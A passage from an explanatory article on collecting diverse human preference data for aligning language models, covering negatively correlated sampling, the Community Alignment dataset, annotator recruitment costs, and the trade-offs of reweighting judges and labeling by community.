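In the other 81% of cases, religious judges have to choose between secular replies, perhaps by length or warmth. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Depending on the model and the value, 60–80% of sets of four answers had no traditional answer, or none that emphasized security.

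Sampling from more models helps little if they all favour the same values. The researchers instead use *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. They do this by prompting a model to write a set of answers that differ in their values. For the bereaved user, a set might contain a religious reply, a secular one and some in between, so a judge's choice reveals a preference about religion.

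One model prompted in this way produced more useful data than ordinary sampling from all 21 models. Common training methods, including DPO, could learn differing preferences much better from the new sets. The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

The method works only for differences that someone thought to ask for. A set of answers that varies in religion and self-expression may still include none that suits a judge who wants an uncle to settle the loan to the brother. A language model also writes the answers, and people with traditional values may see its version of a traditional reply as a caricature.

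### What recruitment and reweighting can fix

Once the answers differ, the choice of judges matters. Recruiting a broad range of judges needn't be expensive for a large company. *CARE* paid its Chinese and Arab annotators $18 an hour. At two minutes per comparison, 200,000 comparisons would cost about $120,000 in wages, plus the cost of recruitment, translation and checking. Finding the right people can be harder than paying them. Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each subreddit, and most of *CARE*'s training ratings for Chinese and Arabic came from two university-level students per language, all native speakers.

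Reweighting is cheaper because it uses labels that already exist. If a group makes up half of a model's users but only 50 of 1,000 judges, a developer can count each of its members ten times and each of the others about half a time. The cost is more noise. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which here is about 190. The reweighted sample is as imprecise as an ordinary sample of 190 people, although the developer paid for 1,000. If the 50 judges are mostly students abroad, reweighting also gives those students' opinions ten times the influence and leaves farmers at home without any.

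Builders usually can't reweight individual forum voters because they don't know who voted. They could give some subreddits or forums more weight than others, but that would change the mix of prompts and answers as well as the mix of voters. Reweighting also can't help when all the candidate answers are alike.

Even a representative sample produces a single label for each pair, so people whose preferences are outvoted may rarely get the answers they want. Training a separate model for each country wouldn't solve this, because Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they surveyed. Labeling data by community, as Kumar and colleagues did, keeps the groups' preferences separate, but someone has to decide which community a user belongs to. In their test, answers for the wrong subreddit did worse than answers for the right one in all five groups. A chatbot that guessed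 a user's values from language or location would often pick the wrong community, for example by assuming that everyone who writes in Chinese wants the same advice about a father who can no longer live alone.
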